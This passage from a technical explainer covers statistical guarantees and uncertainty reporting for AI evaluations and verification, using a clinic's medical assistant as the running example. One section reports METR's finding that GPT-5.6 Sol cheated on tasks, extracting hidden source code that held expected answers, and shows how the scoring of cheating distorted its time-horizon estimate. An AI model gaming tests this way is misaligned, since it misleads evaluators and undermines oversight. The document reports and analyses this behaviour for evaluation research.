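| 1% | 99th | 0.98 | None |

At a 20 percent error rate, the filtered answer still contains a false claim, which the method allows in some answers. At 10 percent, the remaining claims are all true, but they tell the man only what to avoid. The filter deleted a true claim about paracetamol because it scored lower than a false one, and it can't add the maximum dose, which the original answer never mentioned.

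### How much text the filter removes

Mohri and Hashimoto tested the filter on answers from GPT-4, now an old model, with 50 questions of each type. They measured confidence in each claim by its agreement with five extra sampled answers.

| Task | Answers with no false claims, before | After | Claims removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short biographies | 25–30% | 80% | About half |
| Questions typed into Google | 78% | 93% | About a quarter |
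| Mathematics problems | 75% | About 90% | About a tenth |

Biographies lost the most content because the model made so many mistakes in them. If an assistant's answers were already free of false claims 90 percent of the time, they would lose almost nothing at a permitted error rate of 10 percent.

Medical answers from a weaker model lost far more of their claims. *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods* (Cherian, Gibbs and Candès, 2024) applied a 10 percent limit to GPT-3.5-Turbo's answers and kept an average of 24 percent of the claims. Combining four confidence scores, with weights chosen to preserve as many claims as possible, raised the average to 39 percent.

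The method also lets the guarantee vary between answers. It estimates how high the permitted error rate must be to keep about 70 percent of an answer's claims, then reports the matching probability that the claims it keeps are free of errors. When the model was asked how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90 percent guarantee required removing nearly all of its answer, while a 63 percent guarantee required removing almost none. The reported probabilities ranged from about 50 to 85 percent and matched the observed rates well. A clinic could use them to decide which answers a pharmacist should review.

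### Guarantees that empty answers can meet

An answer with no claims contains no false ones, so the filter can meet its target by deleting everything. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, therefore also report how many answers still contain a claim, and how often those answers are free of errors. If the filter empties a share $e$ of all answers and exactly meets its target, then

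$$\text{share of non-empty answers with no false claims} = \frac{1-\alpha-e}{1-e}.$$

If $\alpha$ = 0.1 and half the answers are empty, as few as 80 percent of the others may be free of errors. If the filter empties 90 percent of the answers, every remaining one could contain a false claim and the guarantee would still hold. The same applies to an assistant that abstains, because the method limits wrong answers as a share of all questions, including those the assistant declines.

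Chen and colleagues also check whether the remaining text contains enough correct information to answer the question. They studied retrieval systems, in which the model reads reference material before answering, and found that filters set to high levels of factuality removed many true claims. The filters kept more true claims when the scorer could read the reference material. Using a larger scorer did not reliably help. On biographies, a small model trained to judge whether a text supports a claim did as well as or better than much larger language models. Chen and colleagues report that the small model used less than a hundredth of the computation, though their estimates imply about a 29-fold reduction compared with a single pass by gpt-oss-20b, one of the larger models. Sampling gpt-oss-20b's score several times would widen the gap.

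These experiments assumed that the reference always contained what the model needed. A real search tool sometimes returns the wrong page, so a clinic should expect to lose more text or answer fewer questions.

### Guarantees for groups

The clinic could set a separate threshold for each type of medicine, but each would need its own labelled examples, and many patients take several types. Cherian and colleagues instead fit a threshold that varies with features of the question. This threshold guarantees the chosen error rate within every group the clinic names in advance, even if the groups overlap.

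The test used biographies of people with Wikipedia pages and allowed up to three false claims in each. With a single threshold, the error rate depended on how many people viewed the page. With the varying threshold, it stayed near the target for both famous and obscure people, because the filter kept more claims about famous people than about obscure ones. A patient on a rare medicine would likewise get a shorter answer.

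Extending the guarantee to every individual question requires either strong assumptions about the data or prediction sets too large to be useful. For any group the clinic didn't think to name, there is still only a guarantee about the average over all questions.

### When the questions change

Exchangeability fails if new questions differ from the labelled ones, for example when a clinic calibrates its assistant on adults' questions and then opens a children's ward. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, calibrated 16 open models on one school or professional subject and tested them on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects. Coverage fell well below the 90 percent target on some pairs for every model, and on more than half of the pairs for several models.

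Their remedy gives more weight to labelled questions that resemble the new ones. A program turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and a classifier learns to tell labelled questions from new ones. The harder it is for the classifier to tell a labelled question from the new ones, the more that question counts when the program calculates the threshold. The weighting raised median coverage for every model and made the answer sets modestly larger.

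To reweight, the clinic would need a batch of questions from the children's ward, though not the answers. But the guarantee becomes 90 percent minus a gap that depends on how much the scores differ between the two wards, and the clinic can't measure that gap without labelled answers from the children's ward. Reweighting also can't correct for a revised guideline, because the revision changes the right answers but not the questions.

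An attacker deliberately breaks exchangeability by searching for questions on which the assistant is confidently wrong. In a related test, Chen and colleagues replaced 10 to 50 percent of the true claims in the answers with plausible false ones, and the share of answers free of false claims dropped well below the target. Adding enough false claims to the labelled examples brought the share back to the target but left many more answers empty. When too few were added, the share stayed below the target, and a clinic can't know in advance how many false claims an attacker will produce.

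*Conformal Constrained Policy Optimization for Cost-Effective LLM Agents* (2025) describes another approach, online conformal prediction, which keeps adjusting the threshold as questions arrive, even if an adversary chooses them. A claim filter would typically tighten the threshold after an error and loosen it slightly after a success. This requires the clinic to find out which answers were wrong. The guarantee also covers only the long-run average error rate, so an attacker could do harm before the threshold has tightened enough.

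### When the model's settings change

Changing the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, can also break the guarantee, even when the questions and the model stay the same. Suppose the assistant gives three options probabilities of 70, 20 and 10 percent. Halving the temperature changes these to about 91, 7 and 2 percent. The ranking is unchanged, but a threshold that keeps options above 5 percent now drops the third, which may be the right one.

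Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026), in *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, measured this for eight small models, varying the temperature and the numerical precision at which the models were stored. Operators often reduce precision to save memory. The table gives average coverage, in percent, at low temperature and low precision, where the target was 90.

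| Dataset | Calibrated with the same settings | Calibrated with other settings, average | Other settings, worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU-Pro (hard exam questions) | 90.2 | 63.9 | 50.8 |
| CommonsenseQA | 91.2 | 82.7 | 78.9 |
| DBpedia-14 (sorting texts by topic) | 90.1 | 86.3 | 82.7 |

Coverage was most sensitive at low temperature. With mismatched settings, coverage on MMLU-Pro averaged 84.2 percent across all four temperatures at the same precision. The loss in coverage varied greatly between models and datasets, and some mismatches raised coverage, so the clinic can't apply a standard correction.

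Doula and Mühlhäuser restored the target error rate in nearly all cases by calibrating under every combination of settings and using the largest threshold, which made the answer sets larger. A clinic that controls its own settings can keep them constant and recalibrate after any change, but a clinic that rents a model from a supplier may not know when the settings change.

### When the labels are wrong

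Random labelling errors mostly make the method too cautious. In *IntroConformal* (2026), which filters claims about images, flipping 15 percent of the labels at random reduced the measured error rate from 5.4 percent to below 0.1 percent, where the limit was 10 percent, but raised the abstention rate from 25 percent to 77 percent. Random flips mark some confident, true claims as false, which raises the threshold for accepting a claim. *SCOPE* (2026), which decides when to accept a model judge's preference between two answers, stayed within its 10 percent limit with a fifth of the labels flipped, but in many tests it accepted almost nothing.

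Systematic errors are more dangerous. If the clinic's annotators all believe that paracetamol is safe with warfarin at any dose, they will mark that claim true wherever it appears, and the threshold will be too low to remove it. *Conformal Prediction of Classifiers with Many Classes based on Noisy Labels* (2025) shows how to recover the correct threshold when the rate of labelling errors is known. The method assumes that, for a given true label, errors are equally likely on every question, but a misconception about one drug makes errors more likely on questions about that drug.

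The guarantee therefore covers only what the annotators count as true. In the medical experiment by Cherian and colleagues, GPT-3.5-Turbo labelled each claim by comparing it with a reference answer, and language models had written many of those answers. Their 90 percent figure measures agreement with that procedure, and a physician might find a different rate. Mohri and Hashimoto labelled their claims by hand because they had found extensive errors in crowd workers' labels. Liang and colleagues note that research on uncertainty often leaves the criterion for a correct answer implicit, so a buyer offered a guaranteed error rate needs to know who decided what counted as an error.

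### Agents that take many steps

An AI agent that updates patients' records may take 20 steps to finish a task, and a guarantee for each step provides only a weak guarantee for the whole task. The simplest way to combine the guarantees is to add up the permitted error rates, a rule known as the Bonferroni correction. *Post-Hoc Trajectory-Risk Certification for Modular LLM-Based Security Agents* (2026) uses it as a baseline because it holds however the errors depend on one another. To limit the chance of any error over 20 steps to 10 percent, a clinic would have to limit the chance of error at each step to 0.5 percent. That requires at least 199 labelled examples of each kind of step and usually a very strict threshold. The rule is also stricter than necessary when errors tend to occur together, as they do when the steps share inputs and a model.

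Adding up the steps' error rates works only if each step's guarantee holds. As *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) explains, an agent's earlier decisions change the situations it meets later, so later steps may no longer resemble the labelled ones. Whether a step was correct may also depend on how the task turns out.

Treating the whole run as one example avoids both problems, provided that new tasks resemble the labelled ones. *Conformal Path Reasoning* (2026) similarly scores complete paths instead of individual links in systems that answer questions by following links through a database of facts. To set the threshold for the clinic's agent, someone would have to judge 99 finished tasks instead of 99 short answers, and start again after any change to the agent's tools.

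## Reporting the uncertainty of test results

A clinic choosing between AI medical assistants will usually see one score for each, such as 85 percent correct on 200 questions. That score might have been different with another 200 questions, which could have been easier or harder. It might also have changed on a second run of the same questions, because the assistant's choice of words is partly random. The judge that marked the answers may have made mistakes, and patients may ask things that the test's writers never thought of.

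*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026), which presents a software library for these statistics, describes the usual practice as reporting one accuracy figure per model and declaring the model with the higher figure better. But a model's score can vary between runs by more than the published gap between two models.

### An interval for one score

If 170 of the 200 answers are right, the score is $\hat p$ = 0.85. Its standard error, the typical size of the chance variation, is

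$$\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.85 \times 0.15}{200}} \approx 0.025.$$

The 95 percent interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured accuracy, from 80.1 to 89.9 percent. If the clinic repeated the test many times with fresh questions of the same kind, about 95 percent of the intervals it calculated would contain the assistant's true accuracy on such questions.

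Halving the width takes four times as many questions, in this case 800. The formula assumes the questions are independent, and groups of reworded questions widen the interval as they do in red-team tests. The formula is also unreliable near 0 and 100 percent, where a perfect score would give an interval of zero width. The Wilson interval, which has a slightly longer formula, avoids that problem and gives 79.4 to 89.3 percent here.

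Both formulas account for chance in the choice of questions and in a single run, but not for a judge that marks too generously or a test that is easier than real use. Either of these problems could shift the whole interval.

### Comparing two models on the same questions

Suppose the clinic gives the same 200 questions to its current assistant, which gets 160 right, and to a proposed upgrade, which gets 170 right. The current assistant's interval runs from 74.5 to 85.5 percent and overlaps the upgrade's. Because both answered the same questions, this overlap doesn't mean that the test can't distinguish them. If each had answered its own 200 questions, the test couldn't distinguish them, because the interval for the 5-point difference would run from −2.4 to 12.4 points, which includes zero.

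But a hard question lowered both assistants' scores, so its difficulty mostly cancels out of the comparison. The questions on which their results differ provide the evidence about which assistant is better.

| | Current assistant right | Current assistant wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Upgrade right | 156 | 14 |
| Upgrade wrong | 4 | 26 |

Let $b$ be the number of questions that only the upgrade got right and $c$ the number that only the current assistant got right. The difference in accuracy is $(b-c)/n$, and its standard error is

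$$\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\left[\frac{b+c}{n} - \left(\frac{b-c}{n}\right)^2\right]} \approx 0.021.$$

The interval now runs from 0.9 to 9.1 points, so the upgrade is probably better. If the two were equally good, a split at least as uneven as 14 to 4 would happen about 3 percent of the time.

Readers can't calculate the paired interval from the total scores alone. Scores of 170 and 160 are also possible if the upgrade alone answers 30 questions correctly and the current assistant alone answers another 20 correctly, which would give an interval from −1.9 to 11.9. Testers therefore need to publish either the paired interval or the result for every question.

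Even with pairing, small improvements take many questions to detect. If the two assistants disagree on 9 percent of questions, the clinic needs about 1,760 questions for an 80 percent chance of detecting a 2-point improvement.

The more models testers compare, the more pairs will appear to differ by chance. According to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Scale tested roughly 30 models on DualChem, a set of 600 chemistry questions. Thirty models make 435 pairs, so even if all 30 were equally good, about 22 pairs would appear to differ at the usual 5 percent significance level. Testers can correct for this by requiring stronger evidence for each pair, or by naming the few comparisons that matter before they see the results.

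### These questions, or questions like them

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes two quantities that a score might estimate. Benchmark accuracy is how well a model does on the benchmark's fixed set of questions. Generalized accuracy is how well it would do on all similar questions.

Two assistants could both average 85 percent on the clinic's 200 questions, one consistent, always getting the same 170 right and the same 30 wrong, and the other erratic, with an 85 percent chance of being right on every question. The table gives the margin on each side of the score, in percentage points.

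| | Consistent assistant | Erratic assistant |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark accuracy, one run | 0 | 4.9 |
| Benchmark accuracy, five runs | 0 | 2.2 |
| Generalized accuracy, one run | 4.9 | 4.9 |
| Generalized accuracy, five runs | 4.9 | 2.2 |

Running the test again adds nothing for the consistent assistant, and only new questions would show more about how it handles other questions. For the erratic assistant, five runs of 200 questions are as informative as one run of 1,000. Most models fall somewhere between. With $n$ questions and $K$ runs of each, the squared standard error of generalized accuracy is

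$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{questions}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}}{K}\right),$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{questions}}$ measures how much the chance of a right answer varies between questions and $\sigma^2_{\text{runs}}$ how much the results vary when the model answers the same question again. Benchmark accuracy needs only the second term, because the questions are fixed.

NIST's *New Report*, a summary of the study, explains that the simple formula from the 170-of-200 example is valid for generalized accuracy but gives intervals that are too wide for benchmark accuracy. Two models can therefore differ clearly on a benchmark even when it is unclear whether they would differ on similar questions.

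Keller and colleagues analysed the answers of 22 language models with generalized linear mixed models (GLMMs), a method that is common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. In a simple version, each language model $j$ has an ability $a_j$, each question $i$ has a difficulty $d_i$, and the chance $p_{ij}$ of a right answer follows

$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}} = a_j - d_i.$$

A language model with an ability of 2 has an 88 percent chance of correctly answering a question of difficulty 0 and a 27 percent chance for one of difficulty 3. The method treats the difficulties as random draws from a bell curve and estimates the curve's width together with the abilities.

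The three benchmarks were GPQA-Diamond (hard science questions), BIG-Bench Hard (many reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (several languages). On GPQA-Diamond, the GLMM's estimates of generalized accuracy were close to the simple averages but had narrower intervals. Chemistry questions were especially hard for the 22 models, and the question writers' difficulty labels were only weakly related to how hard the questions were for the models.

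Models had nearly the same average score, about 83 percent, on two BIG-Bench Hard tasks, one about small tables of data and the other about whether logical arguments are valid. On the table task, the models were more consistent when they repeated the same question, but their results varied more between questions.

Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) explains why that difference matters to someone who deploys a system. If an assistant always fails on the same questions, the clinic can find out what they have in common and send questions of that kind to a pharmacist. It can't do that if the assistant fails on different questions each time. The Princeton researchers therefore run each task five times.

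The GLMM's narrower intervals depend on extra assumptions, such as that question difficulties follow a bell curve. Evaluators can check some of these against the data. A harder problem is that people usually write or select benchmark questions rather than drawing them at random from a longer list, so "all similar questions" is a mostly hypothetical population.

Generalized accuracy is also not the same as accuracy in use. To estimate the gap, the clinic could have a pharmacist mark 100 answers to real patients' questions. If 74 were right, accuracy in use would be 11 points below the test score, with an interval from about 1 to 21 points. A larger benchmark would not narrow this wide interval unless its questions came from patients.

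### Small samples

Some tests are too expensive to run hundreds of times. A single task for an AI agent can use hundreds of dollars' worth of computing, according to *HiBayES* (Luettgau, Coppock and colleagues, 2025). The paper's method, developed at AISI, is meant especially for tests with fewer than 20 results each. It fits Bayesian models with several levels, such as repeated answers within questions and questions within subjects.

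The main advantage is partial pooling, in which the estimate for each group draws on results from the others. Suppose the assistant gets 85 percent right overall but only two of five questions about rare medicines. Five answers are weak evidence that its accuracy there is really 40 percent. If the variation between other groups suggests giving the overall average the weight of ten questions, the pooled estimate is

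$$\frac{2 + 10 \times 0.85}{5 + 10} = 70\%.$$

With 40 right out of 100, the same calculation would give 44 percent, because the larger group has enough evidence to keep the estimate close to its raw score of 40 percent. But the system may really be worse on rare medicines. If it is, pooling makes a dangerous weakness look milder until the clinic collects more answers, so the clinic should also report the raw count of two out of five.

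Bayesian methods also help when a score is close to a threshold. Luettgau and colleagues ask whether a model that scores 24.9 percent on a dangerous capability should be treated as harmless and one that scores 25.1 percent as risky. A Bayesian analysis gives the probability that the true rate is above the threshold. Suppose the clinic requires 80 percent accuracy and starts by treating every possible accuracy as equally likely. After 170 right answers out of 200, the probability that the assistant meets the requirement is about 96 percent. After 17 right answers out of 20, the same score of 85 percent, the probability is only about 63 percent.

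These methods take more work because someone has to choose the starting assumptions, called priors, and check that the calculation has settled on a stable answer. With few results, the priors can noticeably change the estimate. For one large set of unrelated questions, the ordinary interval is usually enough. Luettgau and colleagues infer a difference between two estimates only when their intervals don't overlap, a cautious rule that would have missed the effect of the clinic's upgrade. A model that estimates the difference directly would avoid this problem.

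### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

Suppose a model judge flags 6 percent of an assistant's outputs as failures. Tests against pharmacists' labels show that it catches 80 percent of real failures and clears 97 percent of good outputs, so its false-accept rate $a$ is 20 percent and its false-reject rate $r$ is 3 percent. If $m$ is the share of outputs it flags, the estimated failure rate is

$$w = \frac{m-r}{1-a-r} = \frac{0.06-0.03}{1-0.20-0.03} \approx 3.9\%.$$

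That means about 39 failures in 1,000 outputs. The judge flags 31 of them and misses 8. It also flags 29 good outputs, so nearly half of its 60 flags are wrong.

The correction uses two error rates that are themselves estimates. Combining their standard errors (SE) with that of the flagged share gives approximately

$$\text{SE}_w \approx \frac{1}{1-a-r}\sqrt{\text{SE}_m^2 + (1-w)^2\,\text{SE}_r^2 + w^2\,\text{SE}_a^2}.$$

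The table shows how much this widens the interval around 3.9 percent when the judge has flagged 60 of 1,000 outputs.

| What the clinic knows about the judge | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|
| Its exact error rates | 2.0–5.8% |
| Its error rates on 100 failures and 200 good outputs | 0.4–7.4% |
| Its error rates on 100 failures and 2,000 good outputs | 1.7–6.1% |

Most of the extra width comes from the false-reject rate, because good outputs are much more common than failures. With 200 good outputs, the estimate of 3 percent rests on only six wrongly flagged ones, and the true rate could easily be from about 1.1 to 6.4 percent. The corrected failure rate would be 6.2 percent at the low end of that range, while at the high end the judge's false alarms alone would explain every flag. A clinic with a limited budget for pharmacists should therefore spend much of it on labelling good outputs,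 although people who validate a judge tend to look for failures.

Prediction-powered inference does not require estimating the two rates separately. The judge scores every output, a person labels a random sample, and evaluators correct the judge's overall score by the average difference between the two on that sample. If the judge flags 12 of 200 sampled outputs and a pharmacist finds 8 failures, the judge's failure rate is 2 percentage points too high, so an overall rate of 6 percent is corrected to 4 percent. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science suggests the technique in its best-practice document of July 2026, and tells evaluators to validate any model judge against human judgements on a representative sample.

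### When the scoring rule matters more than the interval

In June, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests advanced AI models, tried to measure the time horizon of GPT-5.6 Sol. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it has a 50% chance of completing, measured by how long they would take a skilled person. Sol cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same setup. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The measured time horizon depended on how METR counted the attempts in which Sol cheated.

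| Treatment of cheating | Time horizon | 95 percent interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failure (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

Changing the scoring rule moves the estimate far above the first row's upper limit of 40 hours, because that interval covers only chance variation under one rule. Counting cheating as failure understates Sol's ability if it could have solved some of those tasks without cheating, while counting it as success credits Sol with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts left METR with no data for several of the long tasks that matter most to the estimate.

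METR does not consider any of the three figures robust. It instead used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared to conclude that Sol was probably not far beyond other leading models at software and research tasks. Because METR published all three figures, readers could see that the main uncertainty was how to treat cheating.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, February 2026) describes a trial that randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with the internet alone or with the internet and language models. Over eight weeks, they attempted five tasks that together resemble the steps for making a virus from its genetic sequence. The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models did so (5.2 percent), compared with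 five of the 76 without (6.6 percent).

The ratio of the two success rates is 0.79, with an interval from 0.24 to 2.62. "No significant difference" is accurate, but because there were only nine successes in total, the data are compatible with anything from language models cutting the success rate by about three-quarters to more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues then pooled all five tasks in a hierarchical Bayesian model. They estimated that language models multiplied the success rate on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62 and an 85.5 percent probability that the true figure was above 1. Pooling raised the lower limit a lot, while the upper limit happened to be the same. The team chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the preregistered main measure. It also estimates success on one typical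 task instead of completion of all three core tasks.

The result also depended on which participants were counted. On the cell culture task, 68.8 percent of everyone assigned to language models succeeded, compared with 55.3 percent of the others, and the p-value was 0.059. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, the figures were 79.7 and 62.5 percent, and the p-value was 0.025. A team free to choose whom to count after seeing the results could have reported either a significant or a non-significant result.

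All the models in the trial dated from mid-2025, so the upper limit of 2.62 applies only to those models as used by the novices tested. It does not rule out a larger effect from newer models.

### What guidance asks for and what developers publish

In January 2026, NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* introduced AI 800-2, a draft guide for people who run automated benchmarks. According to Smith's *NIST Seeks Public Input on Draft Best Practices for Automated AI Benchmark* (2026), the draft recommends that evaluators publish confidence intervals or standard errors and avoid claims that go beyond what the benchmark covers. Princeton's comment adds that the draft names two sources of random variation, the sampling of answers and the choice of test questions. It also warns that a statistical analysis may not account for prompt format or the test environment.

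The Princeton researchers wanted NIST to also ask for worst-case results and the severity of failures. They found that marking errors can distort some measures more than they distort accuracy. When they removed questions with known marking errors from a customer-service benchmark, nearly every AI agent appeared better at predicting its own failures.

The International Network's document recommends reporting standard errors or intervals, running each question several times, and calculating how many questions the test needs. Evaluators should also use separate questions for adjusting prompts and for the final score, because a prompt tuned on the test questions will inflate the result. They need repeated runs even when the model's temperature is set to zero, because answers can still vary with how the provider processes requests.

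But the document excludes red teaming, tests of AI agents and studies of how much a model helps people, so it covers neither METR's measurement nor the biology trial. These kinds of tests have the fewest trials and the most debatable scoring rules, and developers rely on them for some of their most serious safety claims.

In July 2026, NIST (2026) announced the AI Technology Evaluation, a voluntary programme of blind tests. Organisations can submit private datasets, and NIST tests models on them without releasing the data, so developers can't train on the questions. The programme began with three image-analysis tasks, in quantum science, genomics and public safety. In its road map, NIST (2026) says that it will publish a measure of uncertainty with every score. Blind testing addresses memorised answers, but NIST's *FAQs* caution against expecting similar results on new data and tasks.

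Developers publish most of their own test results in system cards, the reports that accompany new models. They have long had access to statistical advice, including Anthropic's *A statistical approach to model evaluations* (2024), but their reporting on harm has not kept up with it. Kaur found that this reporting rarely includes even the exact numbers a reader needs to calculate an interval.

System cards also turn test results into categories. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that the company treats Sol and two smaller models as "High" capability in cybersecurity and in biological and chemical risk, and that none reaches "High" in AI self-improvement. These categories don't show how far Sol fell below the self-improvement threshold or how uncertain that result is. To judge this, readers need the underlying scores and their uncertainty intervals. Given METR's experience with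 the same model, they also need to know how OpenAI counted attempts in which the model cheated.

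## Combining cheap checks, expensive checks and human review

A clinic can run an automatic check on every answer its medical assistant writes, but it can't pay a pharmacist to read them all. *When to Trust the Cheap Check* (Kiyani, Noorani and colleagues, 2026) shows how to divide this work between a weak verifier, which scores every answer from 0 to 1, and a strong verifier, which serves as an oracle. The system accepts answers that score above an upper threshold, rejects those below a lower one and sends the rest to the strong verifier. The score can draw on grounding, such as the share of claims that a guideline supports, and on confidence, such as the model's own estimate that it is right.

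The thresholds depend on the cost of each outcome. Suppose a pharmacist's review costs £4, a wrong answer that reaches a patient costs £80 on average, and withholding a right answer costs £20 because the patient waits needlessly. If the score $s$ is calibrated, the clinic can compare the expected cost of each action.

| Action | Expected cost | Score 0.97 | Score 0.60 | Score 0.10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
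| Accept | £80 × (1 − s) | £2.40 | £32 | £72 |
| Reject | £20 × s | £19.40 | £12 | £2 |
| Ask the pharmacist | £4 | £4 | £4 | £4 |

Accepting an answer is cheapest when its score is above 0.95, rejecting it when the score is below 0.20, and reviewing it in between. Kiyani and colleagues prove that some rule of this form is always optimal for a calibrated score. If a review cost more than £16, no answer would be worth reviewing, and the two thresholds would merge into one at 0.80.

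A calibrated score also has to be decisive, since 0.90 for every answer would send all of them to the pharmacist.

### A thousand answers

Suppose the assistant writes 1,000 answers, 100 of them wrong, and the automatic check costs 2p each.

| Score | Answers | Wrong | Action | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 0.95 | 710 | 14 | Accept | 14 errors × £80 = £1,120 |
| 0.20 to 0.95 | 250 | 50 | Ask the pharmacist | 250 reviews × £4 = £1,000 |
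| Below 0.20 | 40 | 36 | Reject | 4 right answers × £20 = £80 |

With £20 for the automatic checks, the total is £2,220. Sending every answer straight to patients would cost £8,000, and having the pharmacist review everything would cost £4,000. These figures assume that the pharmacist never makes a mistake.

### Adjusting the thresholds as answers arrive

A real score may be badly calibrated, and its errors may change as patients ask different questions. Selective strong verification (SSV), the method that Kiyani and colleagues propose, therefore learns the thresholds from the strong verifier's verdicts. The clinic chooses a false-accept rate $\alpha$ and a false-reject rate $\beta$ that it will tolerate. Each time the pharmacist finds a wrong answer, the upper threshold $\tau_A$ moves:

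$$\tau_A \leftarrow \tau_A + \frac{\eta}{q}\bigl(\mathbf{1}[s>\tau_A]-\alpha\bigr).$$

The indicator $\mathbf{1}[s>\tau_A]$ is 1 if the answer scored above the threshold and 0 if it didn't, $\eta$ sets the size of the steps, and $q$ is the probability that the pharmacist would see an answer with that score. The threshold rises after an error it would have let through and falls slightly after any other error. Right answers move the lower threshold in the same way:

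$$\tau_R \leftarrow \tau_R + \frac{\eta}{q}\bigl(\beta-\mathbf{1}[s<\tau_R]\bigr).$$

The method also stops the two thresholds from crossing.

The pharmacist would not normally see accepted answers, so a threshold that was far too low could go unnoticed. SSV avoids this by also sending a small random share of accepted and rejected answers for review. If the clinic audits 10 percent of them, $q$ is 0.1 for those answers and 1 for those in the middle. Dividing by $q$ makes each audited error count ten times, because it represents itself and about nine others that nobody audited.

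With $\alpha$ = 0.1 and $\eta$ = 0.002, an error found in an audit raises the upper threshold by 0.018, while an error in the middle range lowers it by 0.0002. These changes balance when 10 percent of all wrong answers score above the threshold. Auditing 71 of the 710 accepted answers would cost £284 and catch one or two errors, so the audits are worth their cost only if they keep the threshold in the right place.

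### What the guarantee covers

Kiyani and colleagues prove that, with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{false-accept rate} \le \alpha + \frac{1+2\eta/q}{\eta N} + \sqrt{\frac{2\ln(4/\delta)}{Nq}} + \frac{\ln(4/\delta)}{3Nq},$$

where $N$ is the number of wrong answers so far and $q$ is now the lowest audit rate. The proof makes no assumptions about the questions, the model or the weak verifier, so it holds even if the questions change or an attacker writes them.

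But the bound is very loose at first. After 100 wrong answers, with a 10 percent audit rate and $\delta$ = 0.05, the square-root term alone adds 94 percentage points. With the settings above, the clinic would need about 55,000 wrong answers before the three extra terms fell to a total of 5 points, which would take 18 months at 1,000 answers a day and a 10 percent error rate.

The guarantee also limits only the false-accept rate. If the assistant's errors rose from 100 to 300 in 1,000, then at a 10 percent false-accept rate, 30 errors would get through instead of 10. Like a conformal guarantee, this one holds only on average, so results could be much worse for rare medicines.

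Kiyani and colleagues found in their experiments that both error rates settled near their 15 percent targets. They also measured how much the method reduced the use of strong verification when a model solved small Sudoku puzzles one digit at a time.

| Method | Puzzles solved | Strong checks per puzzle |
|---|---|---|
| Strong verifier checks every step | 44.2% | 5.32 |
| SSV, 1% error targets | 43.1% | 2.87 |
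| SSV, 10% error targets | 39.0% | 1.24 |
| Weak verifier only | 33.6% | 0 |

With the strictest of these targets, SSV needed 46 percent fewer strong checks and solved almost as many puzzles. It saved less on the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. There it reached 60 percent accuracy with 2 strong checks per problem, compared with 63.5 percent with 2.8. The weak verifier's scores were less decisive on these problems, so extra accuracy required a roughly proportional increase in checking.

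### Choosing among several cheap checks

A verifier that works well on easy questions may be overconfident on hard ones. Hajihashemi and Shen's OMVV (online multi-verifier verification), published in October 2026, keeps a pool of weak verifiers, each with its own pair of thresholds, and learns which one to use.

For each answer, OMVV picks one verifier at random, favouring those that have done well so far. It combines the verifier's raw score $u$ with $a$, the share of the other sampled answers to the same question that agree:

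$$s = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1u+\beta_2a)}}.$$

OMVV fits the three weights separately for each verifier, using answers that the oracle has already labelled. It then compares $s$ with that verifier's thresholds and updates those thresholds as SSV does. When OMVV audits an accepted answer, it uses the verdict only to adjust itself and still accepts the answer, whereas SSV follows the strong verifier's verdict. This difference matters to a clinic because a pharmacist who found a dangerous answer would want the verdict followed.

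To learn which verifier to pick, OMVV gives each one a loss of

$$\lambda(s-g)^2+(1-\lambda)c,$$

where $g$ is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, $c$ is the verifier's cost, and $\lambda$ sets how much accuracy matters compared with cost. A higher loss makes OMVV less likely to pick that verifier again. Hajihashemi and Shen prove that the average loss approaches that of the best single verifier in the pool.

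The tests of OMVV used answers from GPT-4o-mini, with two small Qwen models as weak verifiers. One had 1.5 billion parameters and cost a tenth as much as the oracle, and the other had 3 billion and cost a fifth as much. Both error targets were 20 percent. The table compares OMVV with SSV using each verifier alone, and gives the cost per answer as a fraction of the cost of one oracle call.

| Dataset | False accepts: 1.5B | False accepts: 3B | False accepts: OMVV | Cost: 1.5B | Cost: 3B | Cost: OMVV |
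|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH | 76.6% | 58.5% | 16.5% | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.31 |
| Zebra Logic | 55.6% | 83.6% | 18.4% | 0.37 | 0.40 | 0.37 |
| TriviaQA | 40.3% | 32.5% | 19.9% | 0.29 | 0.34 | 0.28 |
| DeepMind Mathematics | 48.1% | 25.6% | 13.8% | 0.27 | 0.37 | 0.26 |

OMVV also solved between 2.75 and 10.5 percentage points more problems than the better single verifier. On MATH, it selected the cheaper verifier 55 percent of the time for easy problems and 19 percent of the time for hard ones, although it wasn't given difficulty labels.

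The single-verifier runs had the same kind of guarantee as OMVV but missed the 20 percent target by a wide margin, so such a guarantee evidently offers little protection on streams built from a few hundred problems.

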